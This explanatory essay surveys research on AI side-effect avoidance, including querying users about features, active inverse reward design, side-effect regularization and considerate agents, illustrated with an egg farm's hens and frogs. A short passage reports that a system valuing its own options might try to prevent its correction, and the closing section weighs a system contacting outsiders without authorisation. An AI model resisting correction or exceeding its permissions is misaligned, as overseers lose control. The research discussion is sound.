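A question turns out worst when the user would permit only the changes that the other plan needs. Suppose the egg farm's system can ask about one feature. Leaving everything alone scores 4, cutting down a hedge 4.5, and draining the pond 5, while removing the cages scores 6 because of the supermarket's offer.

| Question | Maximum regret | Worst case |
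|---|---|---|
| May I cut down the hedge? | 2 | The farmer would allow only the removal of the cages |
| May I drain the pond? | 2 | The farmer would allow only the removal of the cages |
| May I remove the cages? | 1 | The farmer would allow only the draining of the pond |

The system asks about the cages, and if the farmer agrees, the hens get out.

This works because removing the cages is profitable. If cage-free eggs earned less, the best plan would leave the cages in place and the system would never ask about them. Asking can also remove protection. The frogs are safe while the pond is locked, but a farmer who doesn't care about them will unlock it when asked. Zhang and colleagues mention a household robot that might leave a door open and let the cat out, and there too the user decides on the cat's behalf.

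The researchers tested the method on a small grid where a robot could take shortcuts across ten carpets that its user might want to keep clean. Over 1,500 random layouts, the method matched the questions found by exhaustive search and needed much less computing time as k, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, grew. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, random questions did about as well. The researchers calculated regret without asking real users, so the tests don't show how well people would answer.

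The same group's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* addresses cases where the system knows of no safe plan and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

Such questions can only be about features the system can represent. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point to an alternative from earlier research in which the system offers several different plans and the user picks one. A farm worker who knew about the frogs could then choose a plan that spares the pond, even if the system cannot represent frogs. But comparing plans takes more effort than answering a question, and somebody still has to know and care about the frogs.

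### Questions about the reward

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the designer chooses between reward functions. In its main example, Alice trains an assistant to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight, but her reward covers only price and stops. The assistant still picks the right flight in training, so ordinary inverse reward design reveals nothing about her view of overnight flights. The active version has her choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

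The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

(uncertainty about the answer) − (uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known)

If four reward functions are equally likely and the designer always answers correctly, a question that splits them two against two provides 1 bit of information, and one that splits them three against one provides 0.81.

The second term stops the system from asking questions that the designer would answer at random. It also rules out questions about frogs if no candidate reward gives them any weight. A designer with any of those rewards would be indifferent between two plans that differ only in how many frogs they kill, and might choose either. The two terms are then equal, so the system would gain nothing by asking.

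In simulations, asking as few as five random questions, each with only a few options, gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions for the information they would provide worked even better. But like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training, such as lava.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) lets a cautious system improve by having it keep asking questions after it starts work. The system collects a batch of situations it has met, asks which of several rewards works best in each, and carries the updated posterior into the next batch. Meanwhile it plans cautiously, for example by subtracting the reward's variance from its average.

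In Liampas's tests on simulated grids, the earlier method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. The batch method identified it with far fewer questions, though each question needed a separate answer for every situation in the batch.

| Set-up | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 batches of 5 situations | 6 | 30 |
| 11 batches of 5 situations | 3 | 15 |
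| Batches of 10 situations | 1 | 10 |

When Liampas tried asking for one answer per batch, the system stayed uncertain about the reward. A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers, so the system might need to ask more questions if people answered instead.

With this method, the planner becomes less cautious as it learns. At first it gave up a lot of reward, sometimes staying near the start instead of going to a goal, but the loss almost disappeared once the system was confident about the reward. A farm system using this method could eventually accept the supermarket's offer, but it could also drain the pond if the answers had made it confident in a reward that ignores frogs.

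Liampas also tested features that first appeared in later batches, and the system needed about 40 answers to learn them all. But these features were on the system's list from the beginning, with their values set to zero. If a feature such as a frog were not on the list, it could appear in every batch without the system asking about it.

### Waiting for the true goal

A system could also behave as if someone will eventually tell it the right goal. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model this as a game in which a person knows the true reward and reveals it at a random time. Until then, the system knows only a probability distribution over possible rewards. They compare the system to a restaurant that prepares for a range of likely orders before any customers arrive.

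Their main theorem splits the expected value of the system's behaviour into two parts:

(1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over all possible goals. POWER(s) is how well the system could do from s onwards once it knew the goal, averaged over the same goals. The system therefore has to balance doing well by its current best guess of the goal against staying able to pursue whatever goal it later receives.

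If there is a fixed chance p of learning the goal at each step, the best behaviour before then maximises

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) × (average attainable value in the default state − average attainable value in s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. This looks like attainable utility preservation (AUP), but the weight on the penalty now has a meaning. It is 0.11 if the chance of a correction is 10% per step, and 1 if the chance is 50%. Gains in ability also count in the system's favour, whereas AUP penalises them. The value of the default state doesn't depend on what the system does, so the choice of baseline has no effect on its behaviour. That avoids the disputes over baselines, but the system could again have a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

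The protection covers only goals that the distribution gives some probability. With the egg farm's original figures, the system spares the pond if a goal that counts the frogs has a probability above 5%. If no goal in the distribution counts the frogs, the system has no reason to spare them, however soon the correction will come.

For the hens, this approach can do better than an impact penalty. If there is a 10% chance that the true reward subtracts 100 points for each year in cages, keeping the hens caged lowers the average reward by 10 points a year. Cages add only 4 points a year in profits, so the system has a reason to open them before anyone corrects it. This doesn't work with the purely random goals that AUP normally uses. Those goals give every state the same average reward, and Turner and colleagues prove that only future ability then matters, so the hens' suffering in the meantime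 would not count.

To test the framework, researchers scored ordinary AUP on two of the small grids from earlier AUP work, with the true goal revealed at step 10 of 20. The table compares AUP's scores over 1,000 random goals with those of a system that had no penalty.

| Grid | AUP did better | Average advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box that can get stuck | 78% | 15.59 | 10.27 |
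| Person pacing across the route | 49% | 1.22 | −0.03 |

AUP had an advantage of 472 and 495 points when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect. When the goal was the exact opposite, it lost only 2 and 20 points, so it kept both possibilities open with little loss. Turner and colleagues could not explain the weaker result with the pacing person. They also did not show that AUP is the best behaviour in their game, and they acknowledge that the distribution over goals is hard to specify.

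The theorem assumes that the system can't influence when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues point out that a real system that valued its own options might try to prevent the correction. On the egg farm, the farmer reveals the "true" goal, which may not include the frogs.

### Future tasks and other agents

Krakovna and colleagues rewarded a system for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. The system earns γᴺ for a task it could complete in N steps, averaged over all the tasks. With a reward for being able to return to the starting state instead, the system caused between one and three side effects per episode in the Box grid, where unreachability had also failed, and in two harder puzzles with coins. The future-task reward eliminated these side effects wherever the researchers could calculate the reward exactly. When a neural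 network estimated it, the system caused an average of between 0.22 and 1.04 side effects per episode.

The remedy for interference is to give the system credit only for future tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. This makes the method less useful for reform. A system that restored a dried-out pond would earn no credit for future tasks that need a pond, although it would earn that credit without the remedy.

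The tasks are also the system's own, and what the system can do may be a poor guide to what others can do. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) instead reward a system according to how well those who use the place after it can expect to do. They tested this in a simulated kitchen. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many extra steps the system took, and the second is how many the next cook needed.

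| System considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its task | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Its own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next cook's prospects | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut test, only the next cook had an allergy. A system that considered only its own future tasks cleaned the kitchen but didn't disinfect it, so the next cook couldn't use the kitchen. In the cookie test, the system preheated the oven, which saved the next cook two steps.

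Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let designers choose how much weight each agent gets and how to combine the agents' prospects. These choices greatly affect a hen's welfare. Suppose removing the cages lowers the system's score by 2 points, raises a hen's prospects from −100 to −20, and leaves a worker's at 10.

| Added to the system's reward | Keep cages | Remove cages | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
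| Worker's prospects only | 10 | 8 | Keep |
| Average of worker and hen | −45 | −7 | Remove |
| Prospects of whoever is worse off | −100 | −22 | Remove |
| Average, with no credit for improvements | −45 | −47 | Keep |

The last version compares each agent's prospects with the starting state and counts only losses. It protects a free hen from being caged but gives the system no reason to free a caged one, even though that hen is on the list. The reward must also count gains if it is to support reform.

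A system can put too much weight on others' gains. In a test where agents had to make boxes, a system that gave a little weight to the next agent returned a shared key, giving up almost nothing. With a much higher weight, it carried materials for the other agent, and the average reward of the two fell. Estimates of others' prospects can also be wrong, and it is hard to put different agents' rewards on the same scale, presumably even more so for a hen and a farmer.

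Mathematically, the others don't have to be people. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, describes a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, and a beaver and a raccoon that can't cross the oil. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks three possible goals: the beaver reaching a tree, the beaver reaching some wood, and the raccoon washing in a fountain. If it cleans up some of the oil as it goes, it blocks only one.

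Designers can include animals, but here they had to specify the animals, their goals and how oil affects their movements. The method also counts a goal as lost only if the animal could have reached it at the start. A caged hen that can't spread her wings has already lost that goal, so keeping her caged adds nothing to the score. Pain counts only if it stops an animal from reaching a goal.

*Be Considerate* also uses an animal as an example, a deer that might eat the plants in a vegetable garden. The designers could give the deer's prospects a negative weight, so that the system builds a fence to keep it out. The same method can promote an animal's interests if the weight is positive.

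### Small trials and reports

A farmer who is unsure about a reform could try it on a few hens first. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the reform either reduces the hens' suffering by 80 points a year or causes 20 points a year of new harm. The table shows the expected result over two years if the first year reveals which is true.

| Plan | 15% chance of success | 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
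| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reform the whole farm permanently | −10 | 120 |
| Reform the whole farm, reverse if it fails | 7 | 124 |
| Try it on 5% of the farm, extend if it works | 11.75 | 67 |

A reform that looks too risky to make permanently can be worth trying if the farmer can reverse it. Starting with a few hens helps further when the reform is unlikely to succeed, but when success is likely, most of the hens wait a year for an improvement they probably should have had at once.

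The method of Zhang and colleagues can represent something similar, a feature that the system may change but must restore by the end. In their tests, the robot asked about a carpet rather than whether it could leave a door open, because closing the door took only one step. Relative reachability without discounting also allows trials, since it does not penalise opening the cages.

A trial helps hens only if someone measures how they are doing. A farmer who recorded only egg sales would cancel a reform that made the hens much better off but cut production. And even if the farm can reverse a change, that doesn't help an animal that dies during the trial.

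Reporting a suspected harm requires less confidence than acting on it. A 2% chance that a pond is full of frogs that matter may not justify refusing the farmer's instructions, but it could easily justify mentioning the possibility in a report. Klassen and colleagues suggest monitoring a plan as it runs for side effects that have happened or might happen, which would give a system something to report. A false alarm wastes some of the reader's time, but too many would teach people to ignore the reports.

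Who reads the report also matters. The farmer already knows about the cages, so telling him may achieve nothing. A vet or an animal welfare inspector might do more, but a system that contacted outsiders whenever it suspected harm could reveal private information over a mistaken suspicion. *Task Success Is Not Enough* would also count such a message as an unauthorised change. Instead, the farm's owner or a law could name an outside reader in advance. That reader might recognise a harm that neither the farmer nor the designers had considered, if the system records some trace of it, such as injuries or deaths.
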